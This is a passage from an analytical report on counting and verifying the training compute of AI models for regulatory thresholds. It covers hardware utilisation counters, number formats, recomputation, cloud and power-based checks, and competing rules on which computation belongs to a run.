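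They also conclude that large gaps consistently came from wrong formulas, not errors in OFU. That seems right for the cases they investigated, but it doesn't explain all the disagreement. Even without the 82 miscounted jobs, one job in six differed by more than 10 points. After correction, the 288-chip job's MFU fell to 18.45 per cent, which means the counters still recorded almost 40 per cent more arithmetic than the formula required. The jobs also all used one framework, and the people assessing the counters work for the company that makes the chips.

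In the test closest to a run near a threshold, NVIDIA trained a language model on 6,144 GB200s. The test covered 711 hours, or about 4.4 million chip-hours, enough to pass 10^25 FLOP at 30 per cent of the chips' BF16 peak. The correlation between OFU and MFU was 0.72 at individual moments, but rose to 0.98 when Pedersen and colleagues averaged both figures over each of the 174 jobs. The two differed by less than 1 percentage point on average. A job's total compute depends on its average utilisation, so this is good evidence that OFU works for a large run with a correct formula to compare it with.

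### Turning utilisation into operations

OFU is a percentage, and converting it into FLOP requires the peak speed for the number format in use. A busy cycle adds the same amount to OFU in any format, but a Tensor Core does twice as many operations per cycle in an 8-bit format (FP8) as in BF16, and on a GB200 it does four times as many in a 4-bit format. The European Commission wants every operation counted equally, so the conversion has to multiply the active time in each format by that format's peak speed.

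Suppose the Tensor Cores of an H100 spend half their active time in FP8 and half in BF16. The correct peak is then

0.5 × 1,978 + 0.5 × 989 ≈ 1,484 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

Using the BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s for the whole run makes the total a third too low. A developer whose true total was 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP would calculate 7.2 × 10^24 and conclude that it had no duty to notify the Commission.

Pedersen and colleagues calculate the average peak for their mixed-format run from the share of operations in each format. They use the harmonic mean,

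average peak = total operations / sum of (operations in each format / that format's peak).

If half the *operations* are in FP8, this gives about 1,319 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The figure is lower than 1,484 because FP8 operations finish sooner and take only a third of the active time. Mistaking a share of operations for a share of time would overstate the total by 12 per cent.

Finding either share usually requires information about the model, which weakens the claim that a hardware-based count is independent of the developer's description. Newer counters help only partly. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) states that NVIDIA chips since the H100's generation can report tensor activity separately for integers, double precision and half precision. The counters have no separate entry for FP8 or 4-bit formats.

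A detailed profiling tool can count operations by number format, but it slows the job, so a developer would normally profile a few steps and apply the result to the rest. This works until the team changes formats. During the GB200 run, engineers switched to BF16 alone for several periods of debugging, and the breakdown by format measured on ordinary steps would have been wrong then.

**Padding.** Counters also record arithmetic that the 6PD formula leaves out, including multiplications by the zeros used to pad matrices. Pedersen and colleagues found that for matrices with dimensions of at least 4,096, padding added 2 to 3 per cent to the count on average (about 9 per cent at worst) when the dimensions were multiples of 128, and around 5 per cent (about 12 per cent at worst) when they weren't. Padding could add more than half for matrices smaller than 512, but large models rarely use matrices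 that small.

**Recomputation** makes a bigger difference. During the forward pass, a training program normally stores intermediate results for use in the backward pass. These take up a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them again when needed. If the program repeats the entire forward pass, each parameter requires two more operations per token:

(2 + 2 + 4) × P × D = 8PD.

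The counters would then record 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the example run instead of 7.2 × 10^24, an overstatement of one third if the rule excludes recomputation, as the Commission's guidelines allow. Another 5 per cent for padding would bring the count to 1.01 × 10^25, above the EU threshold of 10^25, although the run's countable compute is only 72 per cent of that threshold.

This happened on a smaller scale when NVIDIA trained a video model with 8 billion parameters on 256 GB200s. The framework reported an MFU of 26 per cent, while OFU was 34 per cent. Both measurements were sound, but the framework's formula left out full recomputation, which OFU counted. Including it raised the reported figure to 33 per cent.

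A developer can correct for full recomputation by multiplying the hardware-based total by three-quarters. But many programs recompute only some layers, so the correct factor depends on a setting in the job's configuration. Without access to that setting, an outsider can't tell whether an extra third of arithmetic was recomputation or an undeclared stage of training.

### Sampling and missing readings

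To total the operations in a run, monitoring software has to read the counters on every chip at regular intervals. NVIDIA's software reads them once a second by default and can do so up to ten times a second. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) reports a 10-second interval on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at a US national laboratory. Pedersen and colleagues used a 30-second interval for their 608 jobs.

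These intervals are short enough for a long run. The tensor counter averages over the whole interval, so it doesn't miss short bursts of work. The clock reading is a snapshot, and on a busy H100 it ranged from about 1,200 to 1,560 MHz. Even so, Pedersen and colleagues found that OFU differed by only about 0.2 points between readings taken every 30 seconds and readings taken every second over 50 minutes of steady work. They advise against longer intervals because the tensor counter averages over 30 seconds at most.

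Idle time is harder to handle, because an idle chip may slow its clock sharply. Suppose a chip trains for 15 seconds at 1,830 MHz, with its Tensor Cores active in half the cycles, and then waits for 15 seconds at 345 MHz. The correct OFU for the half-minute is 25 per cent. The tensor counter gives 42 per cent, because the idle period contains few cycles. Multiplying by the clock then yields either 42 or 8 per cent, depending on whether the software reads the clock during training or during the wait. These errors cancel out over many intervals, but a short job may have too few intervals for that.

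Wassermann and colleagues found this distortion in other counters that measure cycles. The raw readings of two such counters differed from those of a detailed profiler by 28 and 9 points on average. Adjusting for changes in clock speed reduced the errors to about 2 points and 1 point.

Readings can also be missing altogether, for several reasons:

- Some NVIDIA chips can't collect certain counters at the same time. The software alternates between them, and at high sampling rates it may return zeros for the ones it is not reading.
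- Engineers who want to use a detailed profiler often have to pause the regular monitoring, which returns blanks until they resume it. The pause affects every chip that the same monitoring process covers, including those running other jobs.
- AMD's monitoring software for clusters can switch off its profiling readings after repeated errors. According to AMD's *Release Notes*, operators can set it to exit instead, which would make the failure easier to notice.

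A false zero is the most damaging error because it looks like a reading from an idle chip. If 10 per cent of the example run's readings were false zeros, including them in the average would reduce the total from 7.2 × 10^24 to 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The remedy is to take the hours from the scheduler log and use the counters only to estimate utilisation during those hours.

The developer can also use the log to set an upper bound on the compute missed during a gap in the readings. Suppose the readings are missing for 5 per cent of the example run's chip-hours. At full BF16 speed, the chips would have done at most 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The run's total therefore can't exceed 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer can ignore the gap when comparing the total with the EU threshold.

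Research on clusters often treats missing data in ways that don't suit a legal total. In a study of 75,703 jobs on Perlmutter, Cankur and colleagues excluded readings they couldn't match to a job, jobs shorter than three minutes, and jobs run by staff. They also estimated speed by multiplying each chip's peak by the activity of its arithmetic units, without adjusting for clock speed. Both choices are reasonable for describing how people use a supercomputer, but a developer near a threshold has to account for the hours that such a study excludes, and would overstate its total if it ignored clock speed.

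Utilisation can change a lot during a project, so a few good days aren't a safe basis for U. In a job on 256 H100s at an NVIDIA robotics laboratory, a debugging option left on by mistake kept the Tensor Cores idle for most of each step. OFU rose by a factor of 2.5 after engineers removed the option.

### AMD chips and TPUs

Pedersen and colleagues validated OFU only on NVIDIA chips. On those chips, the main reading, tensor activity, is easy to obtain. *DCGM Exporter Metrics*, NVIDIA's documentation for the program that passes counter readings to a monitoring system, includes it in the default list. But according to NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, not every chip or driver supports every counter, so a developer should check the older machines in a mixed cluster.

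AMD's profiler can report operations per second directly, which would avoid the conversion from OFU. However, AMD's *System Speed-of-Light*, a guide to the profiler's measurements, notes that some Instinct data-centre chips lack FLOP counters. The profiler also calculates some peak speeds at the maximum clock, which the chip may not sustain, so the reported percentage of peak can look low. This doesn't affect the operations per second, which a developer should use for the total.

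The data an AMD cluster records over months depends on how its operator set up the monitoring. AMD's *List of Available Metrics* marks some readings as available only on certain chip generations, and AMD's *Metrics Available*, which covers another of its monitoring tools, describes many of the collectors as optional. AMD's *MI200 performance counters and metrics* (2024) says that validation of the MI200 counters was still preliminary. There seems to be no public comparison of AMD's counters with the reported MFU of hundreds of training jobs, so a developer using the counters would have to make its own. A short run of a dense model with known dimensions would be enough to reveal a large error.

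The public evidence for TPUs, Google's own accelerators, is more limited. Pedersen and colleagues cite Google's MFU benchmarks for its TPU v4, but Google calculated those from the model's formula and the training speed. A developer can multiply the TPU chip-hours in its records by peak speed and MFU, but the chip-hours cancel out because MFU is the formula's operation count divided by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed in that time. The result is the same as the architecture-based total, including any mistake in the formula.

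## Checking a total without relying on the developer's records

Both counting methods rely on the developer's own records, so a developer that wanted a lower total could get one from either. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that self-reporting "may not always be reliable" because AI companies have a growing incentive to obscure their results. In the EU, a provider whose model stays below 10^25 FLOP normally avoids the duties to assess systemic risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

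A provider could avoid those duties by declaring too low a figure or, as Erben and colleagues point out, by not declaring the model at all. Honest mistakes, such as the faulty formula that roughly tripled the operation counts of some NVIDIA jobs, are another reason for an independent check. If rival states ever agree to limit training, none is likely to accept the others' totals on trust.

### What a cloud company can see

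Many developers rent their clusters from cloud companies, which keep their own records. Heim and colleagues distinguish two ways a cloud company could use these records. Compute accounting estimates how many operations a customer used. Workload classification identifies the kind of work, such as training or inference (running a finished model to answer users).

Heim and colleagues based their survey of the available records on privacy policies, public documents and conversations with cloud companies.

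| Level | Examples | Do cloud companies collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of machines rented, hours of use | Yes |
| Cluster | Power consumption, network traffic between machines | Yes |
| Machine | Activity of the chips' cores, memory traffic | Some do |
| Program | Code, data, training settings | No |

Customers would find it very hard to alter the billing records. They could change their programs in ways that distort the cluster and machine readings, but this would probably slow the programs down.

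A cloud company can make a rough hardware-based count from its billing records if it assumes a figure for utilisation. Suppose the developer of the example run declares 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 25.7 days on 8,192 H100s, but its cloud company billed it for 40 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, 40 days corresponds to 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. The extra 2.8 million chip-hours could have gone into the same model, a different model, or inference.

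A customer's total is therefore an upper bound on the compute that any one of its runs used at that company, so accounting can rule customers out even without classification. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10^26 operations takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. That seems too high, since about 38,000 would be enough for the same period if utilisation is measured against the chip's BF16 peak. Few customers rent even that many. The EU threshold requires only a tenth as many chips, which leaves more customers to examine.

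Counters and network records can narrow the estimate. Traffic between machines indicates which ones worked on the same job, and traffic into and out of the cluster can show whether machines elsewhere took part. The speed available to a customer also matters, because a developer that divides its training among several companies may stay below the threshold at each one.

Classification relies on large training runs looking different from most other work. They keep thousands of chips steadily busy, the machines communicate in regular patterns, and little data goes to or from the internet. Classifiers trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. Heim and colleagues doubt that this accuracy would carry over to commercial clusters, because researchers ran most of the jobs and used only a few hardware setups. They add that even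 a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Even if a perfect classifier labelled all the extra 2.8 million chip-hours as training, the cloud company couldn't tell whether they were used to train the declared model. That depends on which checkpoint each job loaded, and cloud companies don't normally inspect their customers' code and data.

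### Testing a declared total

The easiest check in the study by Erben and colleagues is to compare the provider's two counts. They would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten, or any mismatch between the counts and other information from the provider, as evidence of non-compliance. They allow such a large difference partly because honest estimates from the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two.

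A tolerance of a factor of ten is far too loose for a model near the threshold. If the true total were 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the provider declared 9 × 10^24, the two figures would differ by a factor of 2.2, only slightly more than estimates made in good faith can differ. The provider also supplies the inputs to both counts, so it could make them agree.

A regulator could calculate a third figure from energy use, which providers already have to document. If an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.2 kilowatts, the example run's 5.06 million chip-hours would use about 6.1 gigawatt-hours. A regulator that knew the energy but assumed 1 kilowatt per chip would infer 6.1 million chip-hours and a total of 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 20 per cent too high. That estimate is still accurate enough to expose a large understatement, provided that the energy figure comes from a meter or a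 utility bill rather than the provider's estimate.

A regulator could use benchmark results to check a compute total without any of the developer's records. Models trained with more compute tend to predict text better and score higher on tests, so a model's scores could give a rough estimate of the compute used to train it. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models declared well below the threshold. However, better methods also raise scores without adding compute, so an unusually high score is a good reason to ask a provider for its logs but weak evidence that its total is wrong.

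**Whistleblowers** can provide information that other checks, such as meter readings and invoices, would miss. For example, an engineer who worked on a model may know that a month of jobs run under a general research account was a training stage for that model. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues leave open whether those protections are enough for staff at AI and cloud companies.

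### Finding undeclared training

To find an undeclared run, a regulator has to know who has enough chips to carry it out. A know-your-customer rule, like those for banks, could require cloud companies to identify any customer with access to more than a set amount of compute. Another option is a register of large clusters, compiled from company announcements, mandatory disclosures and chip sales. Erben and colleagues point to a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s.

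That cutoff would be too high for the EU. It corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, which at 40 per cent utilisation would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in three days. At the same utilisation, a cluster of 8,192 H100s would pass it in 36 days without appearing in the register.

Smaller clusters are also harder to find by other means. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements according to three tasks:

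- preventing violations at facilities that inspectors already monitor
- making sure that newly made chips go to monitored facilities
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

The eight proposals focus on monitored facilities. Their measures include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, cryptographic proofs of training, and rerunning part of a declared workload to see whether the results match. Reruns are the most direct test of whether the declared work took place, but only three proposals include them. Seven include a registry of chip locations.

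Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection of hidden chips to be the first method to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. According to their review, satellites can reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 8,192-chip cluster is just under that size. They also cite Epoch AI, which had located the facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to an owner. Epoch AI's search covered only large facilities, so a wider one would find more.

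These proposals concern treaties, and some of their measures, such as remote kill switches for chips, go far beyond what a notification duty requires. But their shared weakness also affects the EU, where a company can pass the threshold with a fairly small cluster.

### Estimating compute from power

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter might allow an outsider to estimate compute without seeing any code. In September 2026, a researcher published a test of this idea on two linked V100s, an older type of NVIDIA data-centre chip. The estimator used three signals: the chips' power draw, their memory activity and the traffic between them. It subtracted the energy that didn't go into arithmetic and divided the rest by the energy cost of one operation:

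FLOP ≈ (energy above idle − energy for memory and link traffic − fixed overhead) / energy per FLOP.

The researcher trained small language models on random tokens in 88 configurations, varying their width, depth, passage length and batch size, and ran each configuration ten times. The researcher used two-thirds of the configurations to fit the constants in the formula and the rest to test it, repeating this for 200 random splits. The true count came from software that adds up the operations in each matrix multiplication.

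The median error was 15.1 per cent with all three signals and 12.9 per cent with power alone, which suggests that the memory and traffic readings mostly added noise. A small neural network using features derived from the three signals and the duration of the workload reduced the error to 10.4 per cent. Errors rose when the researcher ran workloads designed to mislead the estimator.

These are good results for such a simple method, but the median error of 10.4 per cent, in either direction, would put the estimate for a run of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP anywhere between 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25, and half the errors were larger than that. The test also used only 16-bit arithmetic and took its power readings from the chips' own sensors, so it didn't show how accurate an external meter could be in a large data centre.

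The estimator also told workloads apart simply, by treating each stretch of activity between two idle periods as one workload. A busy shared cluster has no idle periods, so a meter on the whole cluster would give one total for all jobs. The method measures the amount of computation but can't assign it to a model.

The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data sits in memory and the chip's voltage, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham explain in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). The operator controls all of these factors and the meter doesn't record them, so very different amounts of work can produce the same power record.

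One study used measurements on NVIDIA's A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computation a power record can't rule out, as a share of what the machines could do at full speed in the declared number format. The worst case was 116 per cent, which exceeds 100 because some formats run faster than the declared one. The share fell to 5.9 per cent under the tightest conditions considered, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work at a known operating point.

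That difference would determine whether a power meter could show that the example run stayed below the EU threshold. The run's chips could have done at most 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in BF16. If the A100 figures carried over to the H100, 5.9 per cent would leave room for 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP of hidden work, so the total could be at most 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, safely below the threshold. With 116 per cent, the meter couldn't rule out a total above the threshold. Even a perfect reading would need a correction, because a power meter, like the chips' counters, registers recomputation.

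Power seems better suited to classification. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a probe that recorded 930 five-second traces of the power draw of one H200, a more recent NVIDIA chip. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. This matters because many proposals for regulating compute assume that someone can reliably tell when a developer is training a model, as *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes.

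Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different approach on one H200. The inspector first records the chip's supply current while it does its declared work, then looks for later departures from those recordings. In the test, the declared work was inference and idling, and the method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. It depends on complete and honest reference recordings, and it identifies the type of work, not the amount.

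For whole facilities, the evidence comes from simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) modelled how a large run alternates between computing and communicating roughly once a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The method responds to a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar cycle can also trigger it. It does not give a FLOP total.

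### Confidentiality, cost and legal authority

Developers have reason to worry about what inspectors would learn. Heim and colleagues reply that accounting can rely on billing data the cloud company already has and should not involve reading customers' code. Some recent chips can also run programs in a protected area and certify selected facts about them, which might one day let a developer prove its compute total without revealing its model, but nobody has yet validated this for production use. External sensors can also reveal confidential information, since researchers have recovered details of a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic emissions.

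The effort required depends mostly on how closely someone has to monitor compute use. Screening customers by their bills takes little effort because the records exist and only large customers matter. Monitoring every chip is harder. Kimpson's method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single chip. At that rate, a cluster of 8,192 chips would produce about 930 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need some way of combining them.

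Legal authority is probably the harder problem for the EU. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to document their models' training compute, training time and energy consumption, and Article 91 allows the Commission to request documentation and information. The Commission can compare a provider's figures with one another, but this wouldn't reliably expose false figures that are consistent. To detect those it needs records from someone else, but about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary scheme in which providers ask their cloud companies for data to support a declared total. This data would be less convincing if the developer and the cloud company were closely linked or belonged to the same group.

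It is unclear whether the Commission or any other regulator requested or audited a developer's compute records in 2026.

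## Which computation belongs to a training run

An auditor with every log, invoice and meter reading would still need to know which work to count. Before a developer releases a model, its staff usually generate some of the training data, train other models to teach or grade the main one, test intermediate versions and run experiments that they later abandon. Including or excluding this work can change the total far more than measurement errors can.

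Suppose the developer of the example run, which used 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, also did three other things:

- It trained a larger in-house model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.
- It had the larger model write 4 trillion tokens of text and put the best 400 billion into the example run's training data. At two operations per parameter per token, the writing took 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP.
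- It trained an alternative branch of the example model on a trillion tokens and then abandoned it, which took 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The example model's total is 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP under two published sets of rules, 1.04 × 10^25 under the EU's, and at least 4.7 × 10^25 under a fourth. Only the lowest total is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### Five sets of rules

The European Commission bases its rules on recital 111 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that extends the compute total to activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as synthetic data generation (using AI models to produce training data). In the annex to its guidelines, the Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and then lists exceptions.

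The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* focuses on operations whose results end up in the final model. In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) responds to the concern that developers will game a narrow definition of what counts. Its seven principles count all the money and compute a developer uses upstream of the final system, except for open resources it obtained for free and work it did only to reduce risks to society.

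California's SB 53 is much less detailed. It counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

| Work | EU annex | Forum brief | JRC study | Seven principles | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | In, unless the data is public | Not stated | Out if other models could reuse the data | In, unless free and open | Not stated |
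| Discarded samples | In | Not stated | Same as the samples kept | In | Not stated |
| Discarded branches | Probably out | Out | Out | In | Not stated |
| Training a teacher model | Out | Not stated | Out | In | Not stated |
| Training a reward model | Out | Not stated | Out, unless the two models train each other | In | Not stated |
| Evaluations | Out if purely diagnostic | Not stated | Probably out | In, unless done only to reduce risk | Not stated |
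| Failed experiments | Out if only people learned from them | Not stated | Out | Unclear; the developer must explain its choice | Not stated |
| Recomputation | Out | Out | Not stated | In | Not stated |
| Merged weights | In | In if the developer trains the result further | In, with a shared base counted once | In, unless free and open | Possibly in, as a material modification |

The European Commission's exceptions are optional, so a provider that can't separate recomputation from its other work may count the recomputation and accept a higher total.

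The Commission also uses a narrower measure for models without systemic risk, which covers only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP on private data that took another 2 × 10^22 FLOP to generate. The model stays below the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, although the compute used to generate the data would count toward the 10^25 threshold.

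### Generated data

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed all of them to select the 10. For the example model, this adds 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting only the samples the developer kept would add a tenth of that and leave the model below the EU threshold.

The argument is sound, but the Commission applies it unevenly. It excludes failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. The compute for a whole batch therefore counts if the developer keeps even one sample out of 100, but not if it keeps none. A developer could generate its text in ten batches, take everything it needs from one and describe the other nine as failed experiments.

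The exception for publicly accessible data creates another gap. The Commission's reason for it is that a provider downloading such data may be unable to distinguish it from other public data, but the provider that generated the data knows how much compute that took. The example developer could reduce its total from 1.04 × 10^25 to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP by publishing its synthetic text. Casper and colleagues suggest closing a similar gap in their own rules by counting resources that the developer released shortly before work on the model began, for example within six months.

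Erben and colleagues would leave out synthetic data that other models could reuse, because it resembles an ordinary dataset and keeps its value after the run. They add that developers reject very different shares of what they generate, so there is no standard amount of compute per sample. This makes it hard for an outsider to estimate the compute from a finished dataset, but a developer can add up its own generation jobs. They also acknowledge that their recommendation does not fit well with recital 111.

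The test proposed by Erben and colleagues works well when data generation is part of the training loop. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to train on it, so the search made up more than 99 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues count the search because the positions it produced suited the program's ability at that moment and would be far less useful to another program. The same reasoning applies to rollouts, the answers a language model generates and learns from during reinforcement learning.

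The test is harder to apply to answers that a model writes shortly before its next round of fine-tuning. In a worked example, Erben and colleagues classify such answers as reusable, even though they depend on the model's state at the time. Two developers could apply the test to the same process and report different totals.

Generating synthetic data can take a substantial share of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 25 per cent of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, and describes this as a relatively extreme case. The share in the example is higher, at 44 per cent.

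### Abandoned branches and failed experiments

The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded branches because the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them. Erben and colleagues compare them to research that advances the whole field. Both arguments fit a branch that engineers abandoned, but they are weaker when a developer trains several branches to choose between them.

Suppose the developer trains five versions of the example model on its last trillion tokens, each with a different mix of data, and releases the best one. The four rejected versions use 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the example run's total. The Forum would leave them out, even though picking the best of five versions is much like picking the best 10 of 100 samples. If the developer instead averaged the weights of all five, both the Commission and Erben and colleagues would count every version, although the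 training jobs would be the same.

For research more generally, the European Commission does not count compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Some such limit is necessary, because no company could work out how much of its past research went into one model. But teams can let a program run dozens of small trials and pass the best settings straight to the main run. No person learned anything from those trials, so on a literal reading their compute counts. The exception would therefore cover less work as developers automate more of their research.

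Casper and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether basic research should count, and want developers to explain how they treated it. They object to excluding all discarded branches because they think this would let a developer omit a large part of its work.

### Teachers and reward models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Counting only the compute used to train the smaller model can therefore understate how capable it is.

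The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute used to generate private data with it. The developer needed the teacher's training just as much as it needed the 90 rejected samples, so necessity can't explain the difference.

A better defence of the exclusion is that it avoids counting the same compute more than once. If the 400-billion-parameter model were used to train ten students, adding 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to each one's total would count the same work ten times and put even the smallest student above the EU threshold. The teacher is already above the threshold, so its provider would have duties if it placed the model on the market. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. A company could therefore keep a large teacher in-house, possibly with no duties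 for that model, and sell only students below 10^25 FLOP.

Casper and colleagues call this the "distillation loophole" and argue that accounting rules may be of little use unless they close it. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget excludes the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to teach it. They credit the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final annex leaves out the training of those models.

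Reward models score the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission does not count the compute used to train them. Erben and colleagues agree if the reward model no longer changes, and then count only the compute for running it. They would also count its training compute if the two models improve each other, as in generative adversarial networks, where one model produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

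These amounts can be tiny. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of preference training for Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, including computing the scores from a fixed reference copy of the model. Training the original model took about 80,000 times as much. Yet the preference training raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2, so even perfect compute accounting can miss a change that matters.

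### Recomputation, evaluations and merged weights

The Frontier Model Forum leaves out recomputation because it saves memory without making the model more capable. Casper and colleagues would count it to prevent gaming. The Forum's approach gives a better measure of capability, because developers of identical models may recompute different amounts.

Erben and colleagues don't give a rule for recomputation. Their test would probably include it, because the repeated results depend on the model's current state and feed into its updates. They also recommend reporting the geometric mean of the architecture-based and hardware-based counts. With full recomputation, which raises the hardware-based count for the example run to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the mean would be

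√(7.2 × 9.6) × 10^24 ≈ 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

so part of the recomputation would enter the total in any case.

The European Commission exempts evaluation compute only if the work is "purely diagnostic", such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. A test used to choose which checkpoint to train further is harder to describe as purely diagnostic. Casper and colleagues would also exempt training a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can show that it doesn't increase capabilities. Erben and colleagues oppose exemptions for safety training because it often improves capabilities too. The Commission counts all compute that directly updates parameters, whatever the purpose.

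Sources disagree on how to count compute when a developer merges the weights of several models. If the models are versions of a shared base model, Erben and colleagues count the base model's training once and add the extra training of each version. But if a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, they would have the developer report only the largest of the ten totals, because they think combining models mostly draws on capabilities the models already have. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way. The Commission adds up the training compute for all the weights that go into the model, which gives 10^26 FLOP. The Forum would do the same if the developer trained the combined model further.

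### A definition based on cause and effect

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the widest definition, which counts every digital computation that could have changed a given output of the model. This set, which Aguirre calls the compute causal graph, includes data preparation, training and fine-tuning. If another AI model produced some of the data, the computations behind that model count too, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the input.

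Aguirre's definition covers new techniques without needing a new rule for each. It counts the compute used for synthetic data, teacher models and reward models, and gives a total of at least 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the example model. It is narrower than the seven principles in one respect, because it excludes trials that people discard on their own judgement.

Aguirre's causal-graph approach would be very hard to apply. A dataset collected from the web is likely to include text written by AI models, so the graph would extend to the training of those models. Most of them belong to other companies, which may keep their compute totals secret. Aguirre also wants developers to assume a connection unless they have a clear reason to believe there is none, so missing records would increase the total.

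If a university trains a small model with 10^22 FLOP on recent web pages, the model could, on a strict reading, inherit more than 10^26 FLOP from companies the university has never dealt with. Every other model trained on those pages would inherit about as much, so the totals would no longer distinguish large projects from small ones. A developer could cut off the graph wherever a person had significantly edited the text, but web pages rarely show who edited what, and Aguirre doesn't specify how much editing is enough.

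### Thresholds on developers instead of runs

The exclusions matter most to people who doubt that training compute is still a useful proxy for capability. An essay by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind argues that pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act, but that distillation, synthetic data and reward models now account for much of the improvement in models. A compute total that leaves these out covers a shrinking part of what makes a model capable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that reliance on pretraining made the industry easier to regulate because governments could follow companies' chips and energy.

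A wider definition would only partly answer this criticism, because a plain sum counts all operations equally and some add far more capability than others. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 10 per cent on a mathematics competition for school students at the start of reinforcement learning and 71 per cent 8,000 steps later. That training took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. The law would need a way to measure a developer's size, for example by its annual spending on AI development or its total compute.

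A company-wide compute threshold would make the accounting easier because the compute for teacher models, abandoned branches and failed experiments would all go into the same total, and nobody would have to decide which model it belonged to. But the threshold would have to be much higher than 10^25 FLOP, since a single cluster of 8,192 H100s performs about 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40 per cent utilisation. Developers would also need to separate research and training from serving customers, or the law would cover companies that only run finished models. And a duty to test or report a particular model would still require someone to identify that model.

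California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a cost test alongside a compute threshold. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Erben and colleagues equate 10^25 FLOP with roughly $7 million. At that price, a run would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to meet both conditions.

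They see two drawbacks to cost thresholds. Computation gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 each year, so a fixed sum buys more of it, and there is no standard for including salaries or experiments. Casper and colleagues propose that crossing either a cost threshold or a compute threshold should trigger duties. With only one threshold, a developer could stay below it by switching between synthetic data, which needs a lot of compute but little money, and human-written data, which is expensive but needs no compute.

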